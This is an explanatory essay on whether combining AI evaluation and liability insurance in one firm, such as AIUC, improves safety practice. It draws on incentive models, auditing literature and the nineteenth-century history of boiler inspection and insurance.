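# Whether combining evaluation and underwriting in one firm improves AI safety practice

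## What it means for one firm to test an AI system and insure it

A company that builds or runs an AI system can pay outsiders to test it, and can buy insurance against the harm it causes. Separate, unrelated businesses have mostly sold these services, but a few firms now sell both. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), offers a technical standard, audits against that standard and liability cover as a single package (Fortune, 2025). People disagree about whether the combination makes anyone more careful, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what testers and insurers each do on their own.

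### What an evaluator does

Suppose an online retailer hands its customer service to an AI agent, a system that can act as well as talk. The agent reads complaints, looks up orders and promises refunds. Sooner or later it will promise a refund that the retailer never meant to give. Air Canada's chatbot did roughly this when it invented a refund policy, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline to it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI insurance whose lead author works for AIUC, lists the case as a typical reliability failure.

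An evaluator is a person or firm outside the developer that looks for such failures, ideally before customers find them. To test the agent's behaviour, the evaluator feeds it a few thousand ordinary complaints and counts the wrong promises, then tries to trick it into refunding goods that nobody bought, a practice known as red teaming. The evaluator also audits the people around the agent, checking who can change its instructions, what logs they keep, and whether anyone would notice if it started giving money away overnight.

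*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures some property of a system or an organisation, from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. Checking the retailer's claim that a human approves every refund above $500 is an example of verification. An audit is a systematic examination of the evidence and can involve both.

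Brundage and colleagues estimated that, at the end of 2025, only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside assessments of the most capable models. Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, and testing rarely lasted more than a few weeks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement in-house expertise.

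### What an underwriter does

An underwriter can start from the same test results but has to decide whether to insure the agent, on what conditions and at what price. Trout and colleagues say the underwriter should ask whether the agent recommends refunds or issues them, how open-ended its task is, and who manages AI risk at the company and what their track record is. The insurer also has to pay claims once the policy starts.

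As a hypothetical example, suppose the agent handles 200,000 complaints a year, testing suggests that it wrongly promises a refund once in 2,000 complaints, and each wrong refund costs $300. The expected loss is then $30,000 a year, from 100 errors. The retailer bears the first $6,000 of each year's losses (its deductible), so the insurer expects to pay $24,000. The pricing formula that Trout and colleagues sketch multiplies the cost of a failure by its probability and by how much the client uses the system. It then adjusts for the system's design, the sector and the chance that many clients fail at once, and divides by one minus the profit margin. Without the adjustments, and with a profit margin of 25 per cent, the premium is $32,000. If the year's losses match the estimate from testing, the loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) will be 75 per cent.

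If the tester missed something and the agent errs three times as often, the loss is $90,000, the insurer pays $84,000 of it, and the loss ratio passes 260 per cent. Every policy has a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. If the limit is $500,000 and a fault costs $2 million, the retailer pays the remaining $1.5 million.

The firm that wrote the policy may not pay the whole $84,000 either. Insurers buy reinsurance, which is insurance on part of their own claims. An insurer that passes on 80 per cent of the claim keeps the other 20 per cent, called its retention, and loses $16,800. A managing general agent selects clients and sets terms on behalf of insurers, and those insurers carry most or all of the claims. AIUC's founders said they planned to work this way in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host had invested in the company.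 The insurers would pay AIUC according to the profit on the policies, so heavy claims would reduce or eliminate its income. AIUC would therefore have some exposure, meaning that it would itself lose money when something it approved caused a loss, but only up to the amount of its commission, which can be far smaller than the claim.

Insurance also weakens a client's incentive to prevent harm, since a retailer that no longer pays for wrong refunds has less reason to avoid them. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) ties its size mainly to the policy limit, because more cover weakens the incentive to take care. Insurers counter moral hazard by charging deductibles, setting prices by each client's risk, and refusing claims from clients who broke the terms. They also work on loss prevention, which includes inspection, advice, safety research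 and conditions of cover meant to reduce accidents. Whether loss prevention outweighs moral hazard is an empirical question, and the answer varies by industry.

### Who chooses, who pays and who loses

The table shows four possible arrangements of evaluation and insurance. In each, the evaluator has passed a system that should have failed. "Developer" includes a company, like the retailer, that builds an agent on somebody else's model.

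| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays for the evaluation | Who loses money after a wrong pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires an evaluator | The developer | The developer | The developer and the people harmed; the evaluator risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit |
| Insurer hires an independent evaluator | The insurer, which the developer chose | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer, up to the policy limit; the evaluator risks losing the insurer's business |
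| Combined firm evaluates and insures | The developer, when it picks the firm | The developer, through fees and premiums | The combined firm, up to its retention or commission; other insurers for the rest of the claim |
| Public or grant-funded body evaluates | The body itself or its funders, usually with the developer's consent | Taxpayers or donors | The developer and the people harmed |

Companies normally hire their own evaluators, an arrangement called the client-pays model. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, and the highest is an auditor who is appointed and paid by another party and has enforceable rights of access. Most third-party audits of algorithms fall below the top grade because the company under audit pays. A rule that the fee must not depend on the result helps somewhat, but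 the auditor still has an incentive to please the client to win next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators of frontier models also need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

Public bodies avoid the fee problem but still face the access problem. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, which makes it bigger than the non-profit evaluators. Nine countries and the European Union coordinate such work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) treats third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption. Most of this testing is still voluntary for developers, and nobody at a public institute loses money when a model it tested goes wrong.

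AIUC's founders said that the company building the AI system pays for certification every year. A firm that both evaluates and insures the system is therefore still paid by the company it evaluates, but it is also exposed to losses on the insurance.

The law professor Weil (2026) makes the case for this added exposure in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*: "competition yields accuracy only when there is a cost to being wrong." An insurer loses money on claims if it prices too low and loses the client if it prices too high. Its capital also stays at risk for as long as the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep watching after the inspection.

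The case against combining the two is that a pass brings the firm both a certification fee and a premium, while a fail puts both at risk. The firm receives the income this year, but any loss comes later and falls partly on others. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, observes that AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that rating agencies risked only their reputations, whereas they would lose income.

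Both sides can be right about the same firm, because the result depends on how the certification fee compares with the insurer's potential loss. One of the founders broadly confirmed on The Cognitive Revolution that certification prices start in five figures and run into six. An insurer with a 20 per cent retention would lose $16,800 on the retailer's bad year, which is less than a $50,000 certification fee, so its exposure looks like a weak incentive to test carefully. If the policy limit were in the tens of millions and the insurer retained much of it, the potential loss would exceed the fee.

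### Three variables that travel together

The argument so far has mixed up three questions: who chooses and pays the assessor, who bears the loss, and whether the assessor and the insurer are the same firm (integration). Supporters of combined firms tend to cite evidence about who bears the loss, while opponents tend to cite evidence about assessors paid by the clients they assess, and neither body of evidence is about integration.

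The choice of assessor, exposure and integration can each change without the others. A regulator that starts assigning auditors at random changes only the choice of assessor. A law that makes auditors liable for false reports gives exposure to firms that sell no insurance. A managing general agent that tests its own clients is integrated but has little exposure, while an insurer that hires an outside specialist to do the testing has plenty of exposure without being integrated. Weil says explicitly that the insurer in his scheme could contract the evaluation out to an independent firm, which would then answer to a company with money at stake. His argument for exposure is probably the strongest in the AI debate, and it does not require a combined firm.

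Integration by itself might mainly improve the flow of information. Trout and colleagues want the people who write the tests to learn from each claim much faster than insurance's usual annual cycle allows, and a single firm can arrange that without negotiating over data. Two firms with a decent contract could probably get most of this benefit. However, an underwriter who distrusts an outside evaluator's report can order another one, and integration weakens that check because the report comes from colleagues whose fees depend on the same client.

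There is more evidence on the effects of liability and auditor selection than on the effects of integration. Courts and legislatures shift losses from one party to another, and regulators occasionally change who picks the auditor, so researchers can compare behaviour before and after. Integration rarely changes without other arrangements changing too. Boiler insurers that inspected the boilers they covered chose the inspector, carried the loss and did both jobs in-house, so researchers cannot tell from their record which of these affected the results. A clean test would compare insurers that use their own inspectors with equally exposed insurers that hire outsiders, but hardly any study does this. Brundage and colleagues found little empirical evidence even on the narrower question of having insurers or regulators pay AI auditors, and declined to recommend a model.

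### What would count as an improvement

"Improves safety practice" can mean at least four things, and a combined firm might do well on one and badly on another.

It could mean that assessors find more defects. The useful measure is how many faults an assessor finds that the developer would have missed, since a raw count also rises when systems get worse. *Who Audits Whom* models this with the probability that each party misses a fault and the correlation between their misses. If each misses one fault in ten and the misses are independent, both miss the same fault one time in a hundred. With a correlation of 0.5, this happens five or six times in a hundred, so an assessor who thinks like the developer provides much less benefit. The practical way to measure detection is to plant known faults, or to have a second assessor re-test systems that the first one passed.

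The measure here is the share of reported defects that the developer has fixed by a later re-test, since finding a defect is of little use if nobody fixes it. An evaluator does not need financial exposure to get defects fixed. Brundage and colleagues record that the British and American government institutes, which had no money at stake, found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But an insurer can use premiums and renewals to press for fixes, which a public institute cannot. Trout and colleagues propose two rounds of audits, with time for fixes in between, and a higher premium or no renewal for clients that leave the defects in place.

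Insurers would measure success by fewer losses, but that measure can easily mislead. Trout and colleagues report that the best-performing quarter of large cyber insurers have consistently had loss ratios more than 20 per cent below the market's, and argue that accurate pricing alone cannot explain the gap. They may be right, but a loss ratio also falls when the insurer raises premiums or picks clients who were already careful. They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses grew by about 70 per cent over four years at insured businesses and by 250 per cent across the economy. That difference could also arise because careful businesses are more likely to buy cover.

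Incidents per unit of use, like road deaths per mile driven, would be a better measure. Trout and colleagues tried to estimate this rate for frontier AI from public data for 2023 to 2025. One of their main sources, the AI Incident Database, depends on press coverage and voluntary reports, so it gives only a minimum count of incidents.

The most demanding meaning is less harm to third parties, people who neither built the system nor chose to use it. An insurer can cut its own losses without reducing the public's, for example by adding an exclusion to the policy. Trout cites critics who have documented insurers encouraging clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. The insurer's losses stop tracking the public's altogether in an extreme catastrophe, because both the developer and the insurer would be judgment-proof, meaning they would have too few assets to pay for the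 harm. Weil accepts that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

The right target is what Trout calls the net regulatory effect, which is the fall in harm compared with a world without the insurance, after accounting for moral hazard. Measuring it requires tracking all harm, including harm that no policy covers, at insured developers and at similar uninsured ones. Claims files cannot provide this data because they record only insured harm.

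## How bearing losses changes an assessor's incentives

A firm that inspects the systems it insures has to decide how hard to look for defects and whether to insist on repairs for the ones it finds. Thorough inspections and required repairs cost the firm money immediately, in inspectors' time or lost business, and save it money only if a defect would have led to a claim. Whether they are worthwhile for the firm depends largely on how much of that claim it would have paid itself.

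### A worked model

The figures here are illustrative and do not describe a real insurer. Suppose one system in ten has a serious defect (p = 0.1). A thorough inspection finds the defect six times in ten (q = 0.6), while a cursory one never does. An unrepaired defect has a 5 per cent chance each year (r = 0.05) of causing a loss that reaches or exceeds the policy limit of $10 million (M). The firm pays a share s of each claim and other insurers pay the rest.

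A thorough inspection then saves the firm p × q × r × s × M a year. If the firm keeps every claim (s = 1), the saving is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.05 × $10 million, or $30,000. That justifies a thorough inspection costing $20,000 more than a cursory one. If the firm keeps a tenth of each claim, the saving is only $3,000, and the cursory inspection is more profitable. The firm breaks even on the thorough inspection when it keeps two-thirds of each claim.

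Insisting on a repair is a separate decision, because the client may leave for a less demanding insurer. If the chance of this is 30 per cent (k = 0.3) and the client is worth $400,000 a year to the firm (m), insisting costs the firm k × m, or $120,000, on average. It saves r × s × M, which is $500,000 for a firm that bears the full cost of claims and $50,000 for one that bears a tenth.

| Whose money is at stake | Yearly value of a thorough inspection (extra cost $20,000) | Yearly value of repairing a known defect (expected lost business $120,000) |
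|---|---|---|
| Firm that keeps every claim | $30,000 | $500,000 |
| Firm that keeps half of each claim | $15,000 | $250,000 |
| Firm that keeps a tenth of each claim | $3,000 | $50,000 |
| Managing general agent with $2 million of commission at stake | $6,000 | $100,000 |
| The public, if the loss would be $5 billion | $15 million | $250 million |

A firm that keeps half of each claim would insist on repairing a defect reported to it, but it would not pay to look for one. The inspection figures also overstate the value of inspecting, because finding a defect saves money only if it is repaired, and demanding the repair risks losing the client's business. Subtracting $120,000 for that risk reduces the value of finding a defect to $380,000 for a firm that keeps all of each claim. A thorough inspection finds one 6 per cent of the time, so the inspection's value drops from $30,000 to $22,800,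 barely above its cost. By this calculation, a firm has to keep about 91 per cent of each claim before it will both inspect thoroughly and act on what it finds.

The managing general agent in the table pays no claims, but a single $10 million claim would eliminate the $2 million commission it expects from all its clients. Its incentives are stronger than those of a firm that pays a tenth of each claim, but still too weak for it to take either step. The fear that insurers would stop working with it after a bad year could make them strong enough.

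The firms' figures stay the same in the last row, where the same defect could cause a $5 billion loss, because claims stop at $10 million. In *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, the law professor Logue (2015) similarly explains that an insurer deciding how rigorously to inspect may ignore any harm above the cover it sold. Logue adds that policies usually last a year, so the insurer can also ignore accidents after the policy ends. If a client reliably renewed for three years, finding a defect would be worth nearly three times as much to the firm, but the firm would also risk losing three years of income by insisting on a repair.

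In the model, a firm's incentives depend on how many dollars it has at risk, and it can raise that number by writing larger policies or by keeping more of each claim. Keeping a tenth of a $100 million policy gives the same incentives as keeping all of a $10 million one. Large policies may strengthen incentives more than the model implies. Trout notes that an insurer works harder when a single loss could threaten its survival, partly because insurance regulators interfere more as its capital shrinks. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention.

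### Saving money without repairing the defect

The model assumes that the firm can avoid a loss only by getting the defect repaired. In practice it has several cheaper options.

A firm that bears the full cost of every claim and finds the defect before the policy starts can simply add $500,000 to the premium and be no worse off on average. Logue and the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar regard this as a strength of insurance. Their article *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) argues that private insurers can set and enforce safety standards better than government does in several areas. A shorter version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, contrasts government mandates, which make everyone take a precaution, with the insurer's menu, which lets clients go without it for a higher premium. Clients who can take the precaution cheaply do so, and the others pay the higher premium.

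The menu works only if the price is right. Suppose the system will run for one year and the repair would cost the client $800,000 because it delays a launch. The client pays the $500,000 surcharge and leaves the defect in place. If the worst possible loss is $10 million, that is sensible, since the repair costs more than the expected harm it would prevent. But if the loss could reach $5 billion, the expected harm is $250 million, and the surcharge is still $500,000.

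The surcharge also gives the client a reason to hide the defect. Checking every application in full is expensive, so insurers often accept the answers and investigate only the clients who later make a claim. If an insurer finds a material falsehood that it relied on, it can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend this in the Cato Institute version as a cheap way to keep applicants honest. In the model, the threat of cancellation only just offsets the gain from lying. Hiding the defect saves $500,000 and carries a 5 per cent chance of losing $10 million in cover, an average loss of $500,000. If the insurer can prove the lie only half the time, the average loss falls to $250,000, and the client gains by lying. A client can also avoid lying by never testing its own system, since it cannot misstate a fault it does not know about.

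An evaluator does better work when the client's engineers volunteer their suspicions. Engineers have less reason to do so when a combined firm does the evaluation, because the evaluator's colleagues set the client's premium. An evaluator who sells no insurance can promise not to tell the underwriter what the engineers say.

Once the firm has sold the policy, it may also have a reason to hide defects. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that the premium no longer changes after the sale, so the insurer keeps the savings from any accident it prevents. This gives it a reason to press for a quiet repair, but not to tell anyone else. Suppose the defect has already caused $2 million of small losses that nobody has traced to the system, and publicity would bring in those claims. A firm that bears all the losses saves $2 million by staying silent, a firm that bears a tenth saves $200,000, and an evaluator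 with no insurance business saves nothing. If the repair itself would reveal the defect, the firm that bears all the losses may prefer not to fix it, because a 5 per cent chance of a $10 million claim costs less on average than a certain $2 million. Bearing losses therefore makes an assessor look harder for defects but also more inclined to keep its findings private, so other companies that use the same model never hear about the fault.

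An insurer can also reduce liability without reducing harm, which Trout considers the most severe way insurance can fail as regulation. The article cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who hid damaging information, and on discrimination insurers that mostly coached employers to avoid lawsuits instead of making workplaces fairer. When such tactics cost less than improving safety, an insurer has an incentive to choose them.

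Clear and strict liability makes it less useful for a client to look careful on paper, because the client pays for the harm either way. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. Trout observes that an insurer with a monopoly might then prefer normal practice to stay undemanding. It would push careless clients up to the standard but have little interest in research that raised it for everyone.

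An insurer can also exclude the risk altogether, which leaves it with no exposure and so no reason to inspect. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report that US state commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

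Competition can strengthen or weaken an insurer's incentive to prevent losses. Ben-Shahar and Logue expect it to help, because an insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent losses can cut its premiums and win customers. But if the firm in the model pays for a thorough inspection and the client repairs the defect, a rival can offer the safer client the same low premium next year without having paid for the inspection. The client may even decide it no longer needs insurance. Trout takes the point about rivals from the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, and supports it with studies showing that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

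Price wars make it harder to impose conditions. Suppose rivals start accepting clients without asking for repairs, and the chance of losing a client by requiring one rises from 30 to 80 per cent. Lower premiums also cut the client's value from $400,000 to $250,000, but the expected cost of insisting on the repair still rises from $120,000 to $200,000. Insisting is then profitable only if the firm bears at least 40 per cent of each claim, up from 24 per cent. Trout adds that insurers in a new market may deliberately underprice small policies to gain market share and collect claims data faster than their rivals.

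### The dispute over insurance as regulation

Ben-Shahar and Logue answer the textbook objection about moral hazard by arguing that insurers have better information than government and more to lose from using it badly. An insurer that sets a poor premium loses profit and may eventually go out of business, whereas a regulator that sets a poor standard does not pay for the resulting accidents. Insurers also gain from precautions that no single client would pay for. Their example is LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps the police recover stolen cars. Because thieves cannot tell which cars have one, each transmitter also protects the neighbours' cars. The driver who buys it gains nothing from that wider protection, but an insurer that covers the whole street does, and insurers have often given 20 per cent discounts for fitting one.

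By 2015 Logue was calling this the most optimistic version of the story. Logue concedes that an insurer can raise prices or cancel cover but cannot compel anyone. Many insurers also barely adjust premiums to a client's behaviour because gathering the information costs too much. If an insurer does nothing to influence its clients, the only effect of its cover on their behaviour is moral hazard.

Trout reports that Abraham and Schwarcz, who coined the term "regulation thesis" and attacked the idea in 2022, think a deductible is better understood as an absence of insurance than as a tool for reducing carelessness. On their view, the client takes care over the first $6,000 because that amount is uninsured. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour more than its size suggests. Sceptics judge insurers by their net regulatory effect, and an insurer that inspects diligently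 can still fail that test.

Two hypothetical clients know they have the same defect, which each could repair for $300,000. Left unrepaired, it gives each a 5 per cent chance of a $10 million loss over the year. The first is a large company that could pay for the loss. Without insurance, its expected loss is $500,000, so it makes the repair. With full cover at a standard price, it has no financial reason to do so, and makes the repair only if the insurer finds the defect and insists, which happens six times in ten. The insurer can point to defects that its inspectors caught, but without insurance the company would have fixed all of those and the four in ten that the inspectors missed.

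The other client is a start-up with $3 million in assets, which buys insurance because a customer requires it. Without insurance, the start-up could lose only what it owns, so the defect would cost it $150,000 on average, and it would not repair it. With insurance, the inspectors find the defect six times in ten and force a repair. The inspection therefore makes the start-up safer, even though the same insurer's inspection made the large company more dangerous.

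Trout builds a general framework on this contrast, in which insurance can reduce harm overall only where something already makes companies less careful than they should be and the insurer's incentives are better. Having too few assets is the standard example. Others include overconfident founders, expected government bailouts, safety research that no company will fund because its competitors would benefit too, and a shared industry reputation that one careless member could ruin. These distortions tend to be weaker when the victims are customers, who can refuse to buy a dangerous product, and stronger when the victims are bystanders or the accident is a rare catastrophe.

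How much of this potential an insurer realises depends, in Trout's account, on four things:

- **The client.** Insurers make much more effort with large commercial clients than with consumers and small businesses, because an inspection costs too much relative to a small premium.
- **The risk.** Large, concentrated losses attract attention. Harms that surface decades later do not, since by then the client may have closed and the underwriter may have moved on. Crime and deliberate misuse are also hard for insurers to reduce.
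- **The type of insurer.** Specialists develop expertise, and Abraham and Schwarcz accept that they can prevent losses. Mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, do especially well, and nearly all the prominent success stories involve them.
- **The structure of the market.** An insurer with few competitors keeps more of the benefit of the accidents it prevents.

Trout's framework ranks situations but does not estimate how large the effects are, and Trout says that few studies can show whether insurance itself made clients safer. The case studies suggest that insurers do reasonably well at pricing dangers they know about, even rare ones such as nuclear accidents. But they were unprepared for terrorism before September 2001 and for business closures during the Covid pandemic. Because the framework depends on insurers seeing the risk, it is least reassuring for a technology like AI, whose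 worst failures nobody has yet seen.

AIUC employs Trout but did not fund the research, which the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which Trout wrote with AIUC's co-founders, Dattani and Kvist, makes the case more promotionally. The academic article does not simply endorse AIUC's business, since it concludes that broad, shallow cover would achieve little and that a compulsory scheme for catastrophic risks, ideally run by a mutual, would be better.

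On the other side, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, base their pessimism about AI on the record of cyber insurance. Trout agrees with them that insurers will struggle to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Premiums would then reflect cruder facts, such as the company's size and the sector it sells to. They could discourage a company from deploying risky systems widely, but they would not reward it for making each system safer. The insurer would have to do that through conditions of cover, which again depends on whether it is willing to lose the client.

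### When the inspector can be sued

An assessor can also bear losses through lawsuits. American courts generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who starts a rescue must carry it out with reasonable care. Logue explains how courts extended this rule to inspections. If a firm takes on a service that should protect third parties, and the client or the victims rely on it, the firm can owe those victims damages for doing it badly.

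Logue's researchers found 171 reported cases of this kind against insurers, in 41 jurisdictions. In 107 the insurer covered workplace injuries, and in 33 it covered property, often boilers and other machinery. Insurers usually argue that they inspected only for their own benefit, to decide whether to offer cover, and that nobody should have relied on the result. Many write this into the policy, but only some courts enforce these disclaimers. In one case a farm worker lost an arm in a hay baler. The baler's maker employed no safety engineers and had bought its cover partly for the insurer's advice, and the insurer had reviewed the machine's design and warning labels. The court held that the insurer could owe the worker a duty of care, and struck down the disclaimer.

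This liability can exceed the policy limit, so it partly fills the gap shown in the model. Logue argues that it would be unnecessary if insurers covered the whole loss, because they would already have enough at stake. It is useful when the cover is too small and the client cannot pay the difference. Another example is an insurer that covers damage to a boiler but not injuries to people nearby. That insurer has reason to look for faults that would break the boiler, but may skip the separate checks that would protect people.

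The drawback is that an insurer can escape the liability by not inspecting. Officials at large insurers told Logue that they limit their involvement in clients' safety decisions for this reason, although he could not verify the claim without the insurers' own data. Twenty states have passed laws that appear to limit this liability. Logue guesses that protecting insurers does more good by encouraging inspections than harm by excusing careless ones. He would change the existing laws to protect an insurer only if a court finds that it sold enough coverage for the risk.

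In the model, a firm that sells certificates has a reason to inspect thoroughly that an ordinary insurer lacks. Suppose that after a serious accident, victims can recover $50 million from a firm that made only a cursory inspection, and nothing from a firm that inspected thoroughly and still missed the defect. The expected liability from a cursory inspection is then p × r × $50 million, or $250,000 a year. An ordinary insurer that keeps a tenth of each claim would spend $20,000 on a thorough inspection to save $3,000, so it is better off not inspecting at all. A certifier has to inspect to earn its fee. If that fee leaves $50,000 after the cost of a cursory inspection, the certifier would earn $30,000 with a thorough inspection but could expect to lose $200,000 with a cursory one. It would also find it hard to argue that nobody should rely on its certificate, since companies buy certificates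 because customers rely on them.

None of this requires the certifier to sell insurance. Logue notes that victims have successfully sued trade associations and Underwriters Laboratories, which tests and certifies products. But an evaluator with few assets is judgment-proof too. If it owns only $3 million, the expected penalty for a cursory inspection drops to $15,000, which is less than the $20,000 it saves by not being thorough. Requiring evaluators to carry capital, or liability insurance of their own, would restore some of the incentive to be thorough. Courts also judge an inspection afterwards and from the documents, so the firm might put some of its extra effort into its records.

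### One firm or two

The economist Victor Goldberg, whom Logue quotes, saw an advantage in selling insurance and inspection together because it would "make the inspector's compensation contingent upon its success." An outside evaluator on a flat fee earns the same whether or not it inspects carefully, and the insurer that hired it may not be able to tell whether it did.

A contract can solve this problem if the insurer can check what the evaluator reports. Suppose an insurer that keeps every claim pays an outside evaluator a bonus for each serious defect it finds. A thorough inspection finds a serious defect 6 per cent of the time, so a bonus of about $333,000 covers the extra $20,000 of work. The insurer can afford this because finding a defect is worth $380,000 to it, after allowing for the risk of losing the client. If it kept less than about 91 per cent of claims, it could no longer afford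 the bonus, but a combined firm would also stop inspecting at that point. Combining the two businesses therefore adds nothing in this example, because the incentive to inspect comes from the insurer's exposure to claims and the contract passes that incentive to the evaluator.

Combining evaluation and underwriting in one firm helps when defects are hard to verify. A separate evaluator offered a $333,000 bonus for finding a serious defect might report a minor one as serious, and the insurer would have to pay someone else to check. A combined firm gains nothing from a false alarm and loses $120,000 in expected business. It also avoids the cost of writing and enforcing a contract between evaluator and insurer.

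Separating evaluation from underwriting helps when a combined firm would bear too little of each claim. In the earlier example, suppressing the report saves the client a $300,000 repair. If the combined firm bears a tenth of each claim, suppressing the report costs it only $50,000. Any promise of extra business worth between $50,000 and $300,000 then leaves both better off, and neither has to say anything improper. If the firm bears the whole of each claim, suppressing the report costs it $500,000, which is more than the client saves, so the client can't offer enough to make up for it.

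The other insurers, who carry nine-tenths of each claim, stand to lose $450,000 a year from the defect. They could hire an evaluator themselves and pay the $333,000 bonus out of the losses they avoid. Suppressing the report would then cost the client more than the repair would. But this arrangement works only if the evaluator depends on those insurers, not the developer, for its next contract.

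## Boiler insurers and the record of inspection

British firms have inspected steam boilers and insured them against explosion since 1859, and American firms since 1866. A non-profit inspection society in Manchester at first refused to sell insurance and argued that insurers would inspect badly, but it later had to sell insurance too.

Boilers became dangerous when engineers raised the pressure. Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch, but many nineteenth-century boilers worked above 30. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, describes attendants who put bricks on safety valves to get more pressure, and a 12-year-old boy left in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Recorded explosions in Britain rose from 104 in the 1840s to 483 in the 1860s, and those in the 1860s killed 710 people. Some of the rise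 was due to better records and the spread of steam power.

### The Manchester argument over insurance

William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer who built boilers, often gave expert evidence at inquests. He concluded that explosions had ordinary mechanical causes, which regular inspection could usually find in time. After an explosion at Rochdale killed ten people in 1854, he told the inquest that steam users in each district should jointly hire inspectors. According to Pole's *Life of Sir William Fairbairn*, Fairbairn and a group of manufacturers enrolled 271 steam users and, in January 1855, founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association.

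Members paid £2 to join and thirty shillings (£1.50) a year for each boiler. After each visit the inspector sent the owner a report, which the owner could ignore. The association lost nothing if a boiler it had inspected burst. Bartrip says that the lack of insurance cover put some owners off joining, and that dissatisfaction with inspectors who bore no financial responsibility led to the first boiler insurers. The earliest was the Steam Boiler Assurance Company, founded in Manchester in 1859. Its successor also contracted with owners to keep their boilers in repair, according to the Grace's Guide page *Boiler Insurance and Steam Power Co*.

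The association's committee replied that insurance would cause more accidents by encouraging a carelessness that "should be punished rather than rewarded." This is the moral hazard objection, applied to boiler owners. The association's chief engineer later raised a different objection, about insurers. *Steam Boilers*, an 1880 item in New Zealand's Inangahua Times, summarises his report on an explosion at Halifax that killed a partner in the firm, the manager and four workmen. The boiler had been insured since 1871, but nobody had examined its inside for more than four years. The engineer said that people were wrong to expect insurers to inspect boilers out of self-interest, because competent inspections cost a company more than letting boilers burst and paying compensation.

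He worked for the insurers' competitor, but rough arithmetic supports him. Britain had 66 boiler explosions in 1870 and, by the lowest estimate given to a parliamentary committee, 100,000 boilers, so about one boiler in 1,500 exploded each year. The expected claim on a £100 policy was therefore about one shilling and fourpence a year, while the association charged its members thirty shillings. At that price, even an inspection that prevented every explosion would have paid for itself only if the policy covered at least about £2,300. Badly corroded boilers were much more likely to burst than the average one, but an insurer had to send an inspector to find them.

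Owners often bought policies of around £100 just to get a cheap inspection. Bartrip cites a complaint in the *Bradford Observer* in 1879 that insurers with so little at risk sometimes did not bother to inspect. The newspaper proposed making insurers that neglected inspections liable for the actual damage, whatever the policy limit.

By 1864 the association had lost so much business to the insurers that it began to guarantee the boilers it approved. Pole puts the guarantee at £300 a boiler and describes it as a pledge of honest inspection more than a protection against loss. Bartrip calls it insurance in all but name. The association had no shareholders and was run by an unpaid committee of steam users, so once it offered the guarantee it resembled a mutual insurer.

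The change in 1864 exposed an existing inspection body to losses from explosions, while its members went on choosing and paying it as before. Comparing explosions among its members before and after that year would therefore be valuable, but neither Pole nor Bartrip gives such a comparison. The financial exposure was also modest. In 1874 the association inspected 2,689 boilers and had an income of £5,236. If those boilers had exploded at the national rate, the guarantee would have cost it about £530 a year, a tenth of its income.

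Both sides opposed government inspection. When three members of Parliament introduced a bill for it in 1869, the association sent the Home Secretary counter-proposals, and board members of an insurer went to London to lobby. The sponsors withdrew the bill that August. A select committee then rejected compulsory inspection, partly because it feared that inspection would weaken owners' sense of responsibility. The committee's chairman also sat on the association's committee. In 1882 Parliament settled for official inquiries after explosions. Bartrip thinks the association's inspections almost certainly delayed action by the state, which should count against private inspection in any assessment of what it achieved.

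### How Hartford Steam Boiler worked

The American version began in Hartford, Connecticut, where a group of young businessmen started meeting in 1857 to discuss practical science. In 1866, some of them founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB), which still sells boiler cover. According to HSB, the founders reasoned that insurance would give people an incentive to inspect boilers and would guarantee the quality of the inspection.

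The company's report for February 1869, which appears in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, describes the routine. Before HSB took on a boiler, an inspector examined the outside and sometimes the inside, testing the plates with a hammer, which in one boiler went through. Inspectors examined 332 boilers that month and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous. HSB accepted a boiler only after its owner had put it in good repair, and it condemned four that were beyond repair. When a plate ruptured in one of the roughly 2,500 boilers already under its care, HSB sent an inspector to the site at once and paid for the repair.

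HSB also compared itself with government inspectors, saying that its staff had found many badly corroded boilers in places where the law required annual inspections. It said this was because the legal inspections consisted only of a hydraulic test, in which an inspector pumps the boiler full of water under pressure to see whether it holds. A boiler with a thinning plate can pass that test. This is an early claim that an inspector with money at stake inspects more thoroughly than one without, although it comes from the company selling the service. HSB's own inspectors internally examined only 84 boilers that month.

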